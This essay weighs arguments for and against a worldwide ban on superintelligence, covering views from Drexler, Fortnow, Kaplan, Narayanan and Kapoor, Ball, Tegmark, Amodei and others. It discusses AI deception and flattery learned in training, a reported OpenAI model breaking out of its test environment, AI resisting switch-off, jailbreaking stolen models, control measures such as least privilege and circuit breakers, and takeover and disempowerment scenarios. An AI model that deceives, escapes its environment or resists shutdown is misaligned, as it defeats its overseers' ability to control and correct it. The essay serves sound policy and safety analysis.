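This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to fear death because animals do, but a weaker one to the argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which doesn't assume that anyone selects AI for survival. If training rewards finishing long tasks, it could instil drives that help to finish them, and a system with such drives might have a reason to keep itself running. Drexler can reply that training will more likely produce systems that finish the task and stop. Settling that disagreement will take experiments on what training on long tasks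 does to a model.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Drexler's point against fears of deceptive AI. In *What Does AI Want?*, he contrasts a language model with a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The genes behind the pattern spread when the deception works, but a deployed model gains nothing by fooling anyone, because its future doesn't depend on the result. Three critics replied that deception already emerges from training. They seem to be right on this point, because if a false answer pleases the person rating it, training makes similar answers more likely. This feedback loop continues until the developers stop training, but it may teach the model only a bad habit, as it did with chatbots that flatter their users.

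Selection might also start to favour survival later. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AIs. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, doubts this even for a ruthless market, since people plan which AIs to develop, much as breeders choose which animals to keep. But it agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals, but the comparison is reassuring only while people control which AIs reproduce.

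### Fortnow and Kaplan on machines that follow instructions

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he thinks of any computer as a Turing machine, an abstract device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces output. Such a machine has no desires, though it can behave in ways that nobody understands. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. Fortnow warns against mistaking this complexity for agency and says that if AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training".

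Some of Fortnow's readers asked whether the human brain does anything other than compute. If it doesn't, then following simple instructions is compatible with having desires, or at least with behaving exactly as if one had them. Fortnow's point about training also seems compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's claims, since they too think that an AI's goals would come from its training. Rice's theorem is a little awkward for him because it means that no general method could check an arbitrary program and certify that it will never resist being switched off, though it doesn't show that AI has goals.

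Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, argues explicitly against a ban, partly on the grounds that AI wants nothing. His *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) replies to Miotti's call for a treaty. Kaplan expects that a superintelligent AI would sit waiting for input. He argues that AI systems that learned to improve themselves would only get better at pursuing the goals people had given them, and that any other behavior would be a "bug". He cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and then finished its assigned task and reported the results, rather than going off to act on its own.

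Kaplan may well be right to call unwanted goals a bug, but his opponents fear this sort of bug in a system too capable for its makers to stop and repair. He also says that if someone told an AI to wipe out humanity, the blame would lie "on us". He is right about the blame, but assigning it doesn't help prevent the attack.

### From "no goals" to "no ban"

All three critics think AI without goals could still be dangerous. Drexler worries that developers will make systems very good at pleasing people, with catastrophic effects on their judgment, values and control over their lives. He gives social media as a precedent. Companies selected its algorithms to hold people's attention, which they did, and he blames those algorithms for addiction and polarisation. He thinks this danger may be more insidious than a rogue AI because it comes from systems succeeding at their chosen task. Fortnow fears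 malicious use and misplaced trust, and Kaplan accepts that people could use AI to design contagious and deadly viruses.

To get from "AI has no goals" to "there should be no ban", opponents of a ban need to add that milder measures can deal with these other harms. Fortnow says we can work to reduce them while continuing to develop the technology, but he doesn't argue for this. Kaplan compares AI to cars, which kill more than a million people a year and which societies regulate without banning. However, car crashes happen one at a time and leave nearly everyone alive to improve the rules, which an engineered pandemic might not do. Kaplan answers that the same AI could quickly develop vaccines, perhaps even a universal one. That would help, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and deliver it to billions while the virus spread.

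Drexler doesn't discuss a ban in the essay. He aims to show that people can get the benefits of very capable AI safely. In the arrangement he describes, some AI systems would draw up alternative plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan or ask for a new one. Further systems would carry out parts of the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, while others watched the results and reported back. Large organisations already work roughly like this. Drexler says that more intelligence would help in every role, and that the arrangement would reduce the risks without eliminating them.

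He thinks the burden of proof favours him, because his opponents have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some safe way of building it exists. This is fair against someone who claims that intelligence always brings dangerous goals. But a supporter of a ban can accept that safe designs exist and still worry that somebody will build an unsafe one. If 20 developers each had an independent 3% chance of producing a superintelligence with dangerous goals, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

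*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay that reviews an earlier version of Drexler's proposal, sets out four scenarios according to whether agency and power-seeking are default outcomes of developing very powerful AI. But even if agency is not the default, AI companies could still produce it, because they are deliberately trying to build autonomous agents. Drexler concludes that building "an AGI", by which he means a single autonomous agent, seems "useless, or worse". Someone who agreed with him could reasonably want governments to forbid building one.

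### Narayanan and Kapoor on keeping control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject a ban without assuming that AI will lack goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They distinguish its capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its surroundings. On their account, people lose control in two stages. Capable AI first gains a great deal of power, and then it acts against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence usually think nobody could prevent the first stage, so they look to alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that much power.

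They would do this largely with methods engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what it needs, so an AI that answers questions about deliveries could look up an order but not issue a refund. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make its important actions reversible. Auditors can examine a system before a company uses it and at intervals afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve everything without checking it or slow the system so much that a less safe competitor would win.

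They expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that market forces did not help in the same way with social media, because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has caused. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large omission in a case against a worldwide ban, because military rivalry is one of the main reasons governments might remove the controls.

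Narayanan and Kapoor also use gradual adoption to answer the fear that AI will pursue a goal too literally. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This argument is persuasive about systems that lack common sense, but less so about a system that understands what its testers want to see, like the imaginary AI that hid its interest in chess.

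They know that leading models have already shown some deception, and call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, and advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. Their confidence depends on a broader claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. They predict, for instance, that it won't get much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But they accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If strategy and engineering became more like chess, people would have to rely on their AI helpers to keep other AI systems in check, which would protect them only if the helpers were trustworthy.

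Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with supporters of a ban about how to handle uncertainty. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. Early in 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, then ruled out an impact after more observations. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can usefully weigh costs and benefits when estimates of AI risk are based on neither past cases nor a precise model. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

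That principle seems to apply to both sides. A government that allows companies to build superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, including people who reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small. The asteroid example has a similar problem. Astronomers could learn more about YR4 without bringing it closer, but companies may have to build something close to superintelligence to learn whether it can be controlled.

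### Resilience and the costs of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, instead of limiting who can build powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report software vulnerabilities, and helping hospitals, schools and power grids use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. These measures would help whether an attack came from a criminal, a state or a misaligned AI.

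They think nonproliferation would make societies more fragile. If only a few companies could build strong models, many products would depend on the same models and share their flaws. Computer worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s, when many machines ran Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. And if someone stole a model's weights, or an alignment method failed, a society that had relied on restricting access would have little else to protect it.

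In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, whose basic techniques are public, and think rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, governments would have to license models and restrict those whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters of these controls would go on to limit the movement of researchers between countries.

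They also recall that the American government once treated encryption software as a weapon under its export controls, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a fair warning that officials can misjudge a technology's future, but if they had been too lenient instead, the harm would have been limited to what criminals could do with secret messages.

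Miotti and other supporters of a halt answer the objection about uranium by pointing to advanced chips, nearly all of which come from one manufacturer. The objection that rivals catch up in months also applies more to restrictions on release than to a halt, because rivals catch up with a frontier that somebody has already reached, and a halt in every country would stop that frontier from moving. If the halt didn't cover every country, the objection would be serious. Both sides agree that training will become cheaper. Miotti concludes that governments must act while they can still monitor a ban, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a society should not rely for its safety on a barrier that one technical breakthrough could remove.

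Resilience could also backfire. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends making powerful AI widely available so that defenders can use it, but acknowledges that this might make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to expand access cautiously and be ready to change course. So they can accept that AI could have goals, but they need to believe that AI with bad goals is unlikely to gain uncontrollable power.

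In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change. They want alignment to be one defence among many, and call resilience the most neglected. The essay classifies views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects, without considering whether AI has goals. They say many chief executives of AI companies believe superintelligence would overcome those obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology.

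The claim that AI wants nothing does affect which obstacles count, however. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. The regulations a company has to obey wouldn't slow down a superintelligence that had escaped its owners' control, although it would still need time to carry out experiments and build things.

### Ball and Kaplan on enforcement

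Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects mainly to what governments would have to do to enforce a ban. He debated the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Ball said any law would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban things people want. He imagined a future model that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences, and surpassed everyone at law and programming. Such a model might meet a legal definition of superintelligence without being especially dangerous.

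Kaplan makes a related objection, that no clear test separates a superintelligence from existing systems, or research that leads to one from research that doesn't, so the only effective ban would stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale. He also doesn't think satellites could enforce a ban, since a large data centre might be mining bitcoin or streaming films. He writes that assuming such a centre is breaking the ban is like assuming that every speedboat off South America is running drugs. But coast guards board speedboats without assuming that, and satellite pictures could similarly tell inspectors where to look.

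Inspectors would still find it hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work, as Aaron Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal. A limit on training compute avoids the need for a test of superintelligence, because inspectors can enforce it without judging how capable the resulting model would be. But it would also ban many systems that are not superintelligent. By early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded the limit that Scher and his colleagues propose, and nobody thinks that model could take over the world. Kaplan is therefore right that an enforceable ban would cover systems well below superintelligence, though it need not stop all AI research.

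Tegmark answered that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies that want to build a nuclear reactor already have to calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is low enough. Ball replied that regulators check that an aeroplane's turbine blades and other parts meet precise standards, but don't ask anyone to prove that it will never crash. Engineers learned to write those standards from experience, and nobody has comparable ones for a general-purpose AI.

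Ball also expected such a regulator to block useful AI for other reasons, such as protecting jobs. He said he would oppose a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not be worried about the outcome. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the government. The two were closer on this narrow question than the title of the debate suggests. Kaplan, too, wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

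Ball's more distinctive objection is that a ban would concentrate power. He argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe just by speculating, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, and the result would be a monopoly or a cartel of governments. He fears a future in which a few people control AI as a means of violence, a protected middle class lives on legal privileges, and most other people have little power over their lives. He thinks licensing could also make this future more likely.

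According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, an account of the dispute by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for never building superintelligence. The condition "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how the research would proceed. This objection presumably doesn't apply to the permanent ban in the Sanders bill. One of Ball's critics, Simeon, replied that governments ban other unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove a system safe before building it. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought developers should have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. He also objected that Ball offered only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or creating a global organisation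 with unchecked power, when there must be others.

Scher and colleagues concede some risk of authoritarian rule, but consider a takeover worse because humanity could not recover from it. Their limit on training would also bind the countries leading the coalition, so it would not give an approved group a superintelligence of its own. But it would give governments new powers to inspect chips and research, which a bad government could abuse.

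Ball does not base any of this on a claim that AI lacks goals or that superintelligence is far away. He told Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. But he relies on a very low estimate of the danger from AI itself. In the debate, he put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at above 90% if there is no new regulation.

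Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a ban would add five percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The ban is then worthwhile on these grounds only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 points. If the chance of extinction without a ban is 0.01%, no ban could lower it that much. If it is 10%, a ban that removed a little over a quarter of the risk would be enough.

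Ball's estimate was low partly because he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the company might not realise what it had built. Ball also prefers to let a technology spread and then regulate the harms that appear, mostly through lawsuits at first. He admitted that lawsuits are no help if everybody is dead, and that they work badly for rare disasters whose damages exceed what any company could pay. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had been a good policy for fire and cars, but is a bad one for a technology so powerful that even one mistake is too many.

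### Slowing down without a ban

Dario Amodei takes the danger of misaligned AI much more seriously than Ball does, but he has not called for a ban. In an earlier essay, he argued that governments should first require companies to be open about the risk of losing control of AI, as recent laws in California and New York do. The resulting evidence could later justify stricter rules, which might be "safety theater" if adopted too early. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, calls this approach dangerously naive on Amodei's own assumptions. He expected powerful AI within one or two years, and governments rarely gather evidence and pass two rounds of laws that quickly.

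By November 2026, Amodei was willing to delay his own company's work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted this. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. These steps need no treaty or legal definition of superintelligence, and Anthropic can reverse them if they prove mistaken, but they leave its competitors free to continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

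Someone who expects AI to develop bad goals must also believe that developers won't learn to prevent or correct those goals in time before concluding that a ban is needed. Scher and colleagues want to stop until somebody knows how to align a superintelligence. A company that delays training by six weeks to improve alignment must think that six weeks of work can help. Both agree that the problem exists, but they disagree about how hard it is.

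In July 2026 the AI Futures Project itself proposed a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A delay of about 14 years is hard to distinguish from a temporary ban, and may last longer than a ban that ends once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also signed the 2025 statement, which he called basically common sense.

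### Whether belief in AI goals divides the camps

Whether someone thinks AI has or will have goals only sometimes predicts whether they support a ban. Fortnow and Kaplan deny that AI has goals and want development to continue, while Miotti expects superintelligence to have its own objectives and wants to prohibit it. But Amodei fears losing control of AI and still builds it, and Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose nonproliferation even if some systems had bad goals. Drexler's view that a single autonomous agent would be useless or worse could even support a narrow ban.

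A better guide to people's views is whether they think there would be time to notice a dangerous system and stop it. Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor expect early failures to be limited and to teach people something, while Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares think one failure could leave no chance to recover. Beliefs about AI's goals affect this judgment, because a system that resists correction gives people less time. Beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how well companies and governments will guard it also affect it.

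People who disagree about the long run can still agree on a good deal of policy. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several co-authors set out what his view shares with that of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario AI 2027 describes a rapid and dangerous arrival of superintelligence. Both sides agree that alignment remains unsolved and that safety therefore can't depend on training alone. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, have independent auditors check developers, and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. The limit on self-improvement would already restrict one route to superintelligence, whatever goals the system had, if any.

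Not all opponents of a slowdown think AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects most of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the United States and its allies must not slow work on their defences while adversaries improve their means of attack. This makes sense if whoever builds the strongest AI will control it. But if superintelligence would pursue goals of its own, the country that won the race might have no more control over the result than the country that lost.

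## The case for a ban even if superintelligence wants nothing

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban without mentioning what an AI would want. Its preamble says AI tools may bring great benefits, but lists concerns that include lost dignity, national security risks and extinction. The ban would last until there was both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

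The condition about scientists depends only partly on AI's goals. If someone proved that no superintelligence would have goals of its own, scientists would find it easier to agree that developers could control one, but they would still have to consider what its users might do. The public could withhold its support for any reason, including that people want to keep jobs they like.

### Why people signed, and what the public thinks

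About 65,000 people signed in the first month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included eight Nobel laureates, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people who rarely agree about politics, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The press release for the October 2025 launch, now dated 27 March 2026, quotes eleven signatories from outside the institute (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, quotes four more. Supporters chose which quotations to publish, so these fifteen show the range of reasons better than how common each one is.

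Loss of control comes up most often. Six of the fifteen mention it, including the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who would rather build controllable tools. But the phrase covers more than one fear. Jon Wolfsthal, who has worked at the National Security Council, opposes releasing any technology that might escape human control, which suggests a system that gets away from its owners. The actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that people could "neither understand nor control", a description that could also apply to a financial market.

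Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living AI scientist, comes closest to mentioning AI's goals. He wants systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", and nobody else in the sample names either danger. Prince Harry says that AI should serve humanity, not replace it, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, appeals to dignity and justice. Bengio and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt raise consent. Bengio wants the public to have a stronger say, and Gordon-Levitt says that most people don't want AI that grooms children and sells advertising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the policy expert Mark Beall mention extinction without saying how it would happen. The other three speak more generally of danger or common sense.

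The institute also published a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults online shortly before the launch. After reading a description of superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would wait until developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% would let companies develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". On this basis, Max Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would accept ordinary commercial development.

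The poll suggests that reasons that don't depend on AI having goals are about as popular as reasons that do. When asked about expert-level AI, 64% of respondents thought that systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it, and 63% said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power, a difference well within the margin of error. For superhuman AI, 66% accepted the danger of systems becoming impossible to control as a good reason, and 65% accepted the replacement of human decision-making. However, respondents tended to agree with whatever reasons they saw, and 67% also thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI. The poll therefore doesn't show which reason would change anyone's mind.

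### When a harm justifies a ban

A popular reason may not be a sufficient one, so it helps to put the same four questions to each harm.

1. Is it irreversible? If not, societies can learn from early cases.
2. Does it take superintelligence to cause it? If weaker AI is enough, a ban on superintelligence would leave much of the danger in place.
3. Would a narrower rule do?
4. Must the rule be worldwide, or could a country protect itself?

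The case for a worldwide ban is strongest when the harm is permanent, when only superintelligence could cause it, and when neither a narrower rule nor one country acting alone could prevent it.

### Misuse when attack outruns defence

Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to misuse by helping defenders. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that this would be enough, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence is possible, it may come too late. It may be possible to secure every power grid and hospital against cyberattack, but AI that can attack them could arrive before that work is finished. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.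 They give little argument for this confidence, though a supporter of a ban could rely on a far lower probability.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. He treats superintelligence as one case of a problem that also arises with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. On this view, a machine that did nothing but answer scientific questions correctly could be very dangerous, even if it wanted nothing.

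That argument may also justify banning scientific understanding in general, which hardly anyone wants to do. Superintelligence might differ from ordinary science mainly in its speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, warns that new technologies would arrive much faster than human institutions were designed to handle. A country that had 20 years to prepare for gene synthesis might have only 20 days to prepare for the next technology.

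The deaths from an engineered pandemic would be irreversible, but societies have recovered from terrible plagues, and only an extreme attack would make recovery impossible. Not every such attack requires superintelligence, either. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to increase the danger drastically, and a ban that applied only to superintelligence would leave those models available. Narrower rules, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting model weights from theft and limiting who may use the strongest systems, could do a lot of good. But they would have to apply almost everywhere, because an attacker needs only one supplier and diseases cross borders.

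### An instruction about locusts

Suppose an agriculture ministry has a superintelligent system with no goals of its own. It acts only when someone gives it an instruction, goes idle when it finishes, and would stop at once if anyone told it to. After a terrible harvest, an official tells it to make sure that locusts never destroy the country's crops again.

The system first considers pesticides, but farmers would have to spray them every year and might miss a year. Instead, it designs a fungus that kills locusts, spreads from swarm to swarm and survives the winter in soil. It pays a laboratory to grow the fungus and hires a firm to release it where locusts breed. Nine days later it reports that it has finished. It has not deceived anyone, resisted anyone or acquired anything it did not need for the job.

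Two years later, a mutated strain of the fungus is killing the bees that pollinate the country's fruit. The minister orders the system to stop, and it truthfully replies that it stopped two years ago. The system obeys instructions, but that doesn't stop the fungus from killing the bees.

A superintelligence could probably have foreseen the mutation, but that doesn't mean it would have mentioned it or treated it as a reason to stop. Developers would have to train the system to check what people want before it does anything drastic. If they can do that reliably, the careless instruction is an argument for good design rather than a ban.

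A malicious instruction is harder to deal with. Suppose someone steals a copy of the system's weights and tells the system to make a fungus that kills a rival country's wheat. The system understands the instruction, so asking the thief to confirm it would not help. Developers could train the system to refuse, but the thief might jailbreak it or try to train the refusals away.

In both versions, the irreversible step is releasing the fungus, not designing it. A government could require independent approval before anyone releases an organism that spreads by itself, and inspect laboratories to enforce this. Weaker AI might also help design a harmful fungus, though designing one that works the first time, without years of field trials, might take superintelligence. The approval rule would need to be worldwide, since spores blow across borders, and it would cover only organisms. The case for banning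 superintelligence itself is that it could produce many different dangers of this kind, and nobody could write a separate rule for each in advance.

The more people who can give a superintelligence instructions, the more often things would go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 organisations each give such systems 100 far-reaching instructions a year, and that one instruction in ten million causes an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% a year, and about 63% over a decade. If only ten organisations had access, it would be about 0.1% over a decade. Limiting access could therefore remove nearly all of this risk without a ban, but it would leave ten organisations with extraordinary power over everyone else.

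### An obedient system in a few hands

Scher and colleagues' strongest argument that does not require AI to have goals concerns the power superintelligence could give the people who control it. They expect a private company to build the first superintelligence, perhaps with a government's help, and estimate that between one and ten people would control it. If it obeyed those people, it could give them economic, military and technological power that nobody else could match, and leave few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule.

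The argument is strongest if AI has no goals that conflict with its owners' instructions. The more completely developers solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, the more a dictator could rely on the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. An obedient AI would do neither, and it would not die of old age.

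*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on an online forum, presents a much less worrying picture. It argues that someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safer than any previous ruler, and that this safety should make people behave better and gradually become better people. It puts the risk of very bad outcomes at only 1–10%. That is not very reassuring for a decision about everyone's future, and nobody has been able to test how people behave when they have absolute power and nothing to fear.

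The essay is more persuasive about the alternative, in which many people have AI that can design better AI and new weapons. The resulting balance of power would probably not last. Together with the argument about misuse, this creates a dilemma. Giving many people access to superintelligence makes it likely that somebody will use it to cause a catastrophe, while giving it to only a few lets them dominate everyone else. Intermediate arrangements may exist, but a supporter of a ban can reasonably ask to see one that works before anyone builds superintelligence. The dilemma seems to be the best argument for a ban that does not depend on AI having goals.

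Some people are trying to design such arrangements. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that military AI should have safeguards against taking part in coups, and that extreme actions should require several independent authorisations. Such a system would obey a set of rules, and no one person could order it to seize power. But people in authority might remove the safeguards when they became inconvenient. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges this weakness, though it concludes that the problem is "not clearly impossible to solve". Forethought thinks that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up dramatically. Afterwards, whoever was ahead would have little reason to sign.

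This harm comes closer than misuse to justifying a ban, partly because it could be permanent. Weaker AI can help a government spy on its citizens, but power over every other country would probably require superintelligence or something near it. Narrower rules might work, but only if someone could enforce them against the people with the most power. A country that banned superintelligence on its own might come under the control of whoever built it abroad. Dean Ball fears that a ban would itself concentrate power. That is a serious objection, but the officials enforcing a ban on training would have inspectors and sanctions, which would give them less power than a superintelligence could.

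### War over a rival's lead

Countries might also fight over superintelligence before anyone had built it. Suppose a government believes a rival will soon have AI that can find the government's submarines and disable its missiles. The government may think it has a 50% chance of losing its independence if it waits, and only a 30% chance if it attacks the rival's data centres now. The rival can promise not to use its advantage, but it can't prove it will keep the promise. An attack may then look like the safer choice, even if the rival's project was going to fail.

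War is unusual among these harms because the expectation of superintelligence may be enough to cause it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues more generally that the worst disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, and not only from the AI itself. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

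Barnett and Scher consider whether countries could instead deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. For this to work, each project would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere. Barnett and Scher worry that changes in how companies develop AI could push security outside this narrow range. They also think that actual sabotage could escalate.

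The danger might continue after several countries or companies had obedient AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where AIs obey their owners and can rapidly improve themselves. In that world, a vicious owner could order an attack while better people were still hoping for peace. The possible results include extinction and permanent dystopia. A later note adds that the first groups with such AI would probably foresee this and try to stop anyone else from getting it, even if that was risky.

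Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, gives a different military reason in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He warns that countries racing to build superintelligence could endanger themselves by losing control of military systems that use AI. This reason is weaker if AI has no goals, though badly designed systems could still malfunction. The fear of a rival's lead is stronger if AI has no goals, because an obedient weapon is more useful than an unreliable one.

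People could probably rebuild after most wars, including many nuclear ones, unless the winner gained permanent control over everyone else. Narrower agreements could make war less likely. Tristan Harris, a signatory quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Xi Jinping asked for an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of their countries' nuclear command systems. That would reduce the risk of an accidental launch, but a government would still fear a rival's superintelligence. A wider agreement would have to bind every power that could build one, though perhaps not every country at first. A ban could also provoke a war if a country refused to comply. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, coalition members could disrupt a rogue project if sanctions failed.

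### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but at least as much because economies and states have always needed people's work.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Most people would then have less income and less influence over what the economy produces. They might still live well for a while on benefits or investments, but AI companies could outbid them for land and energy.

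A similar change could affect the state. Governments educate people and give them rights partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Revenue from AI could have the same effect, and automated police could make protest useless. Culture has also depended on people. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to die out, but AI systems could keep such ideas alive without human believers. AI systems could also produce entertainment and companionship that people find hard to resist, which is close to Drexler's warning about systems that are too good at pleasing us.

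These changes would reinforce each other. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would come to depend on the state as the state stopped depending on them. Every AI might still be following its owner's instructions, even though nobody had asked for the overall result. A bank's AI could lend to data centres because they repay their loans, a city's AI could give them land because they pay the most tax, and a power company's AI could sell them electricity that households can no longer afford.

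*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, a society that had automated its courts and army but could still vote to reverse the change would not yet be permanently disempowered. But people could lose the ability to reverse it without noticing, because the institutions they would use to do so would themselves be getting weaker.

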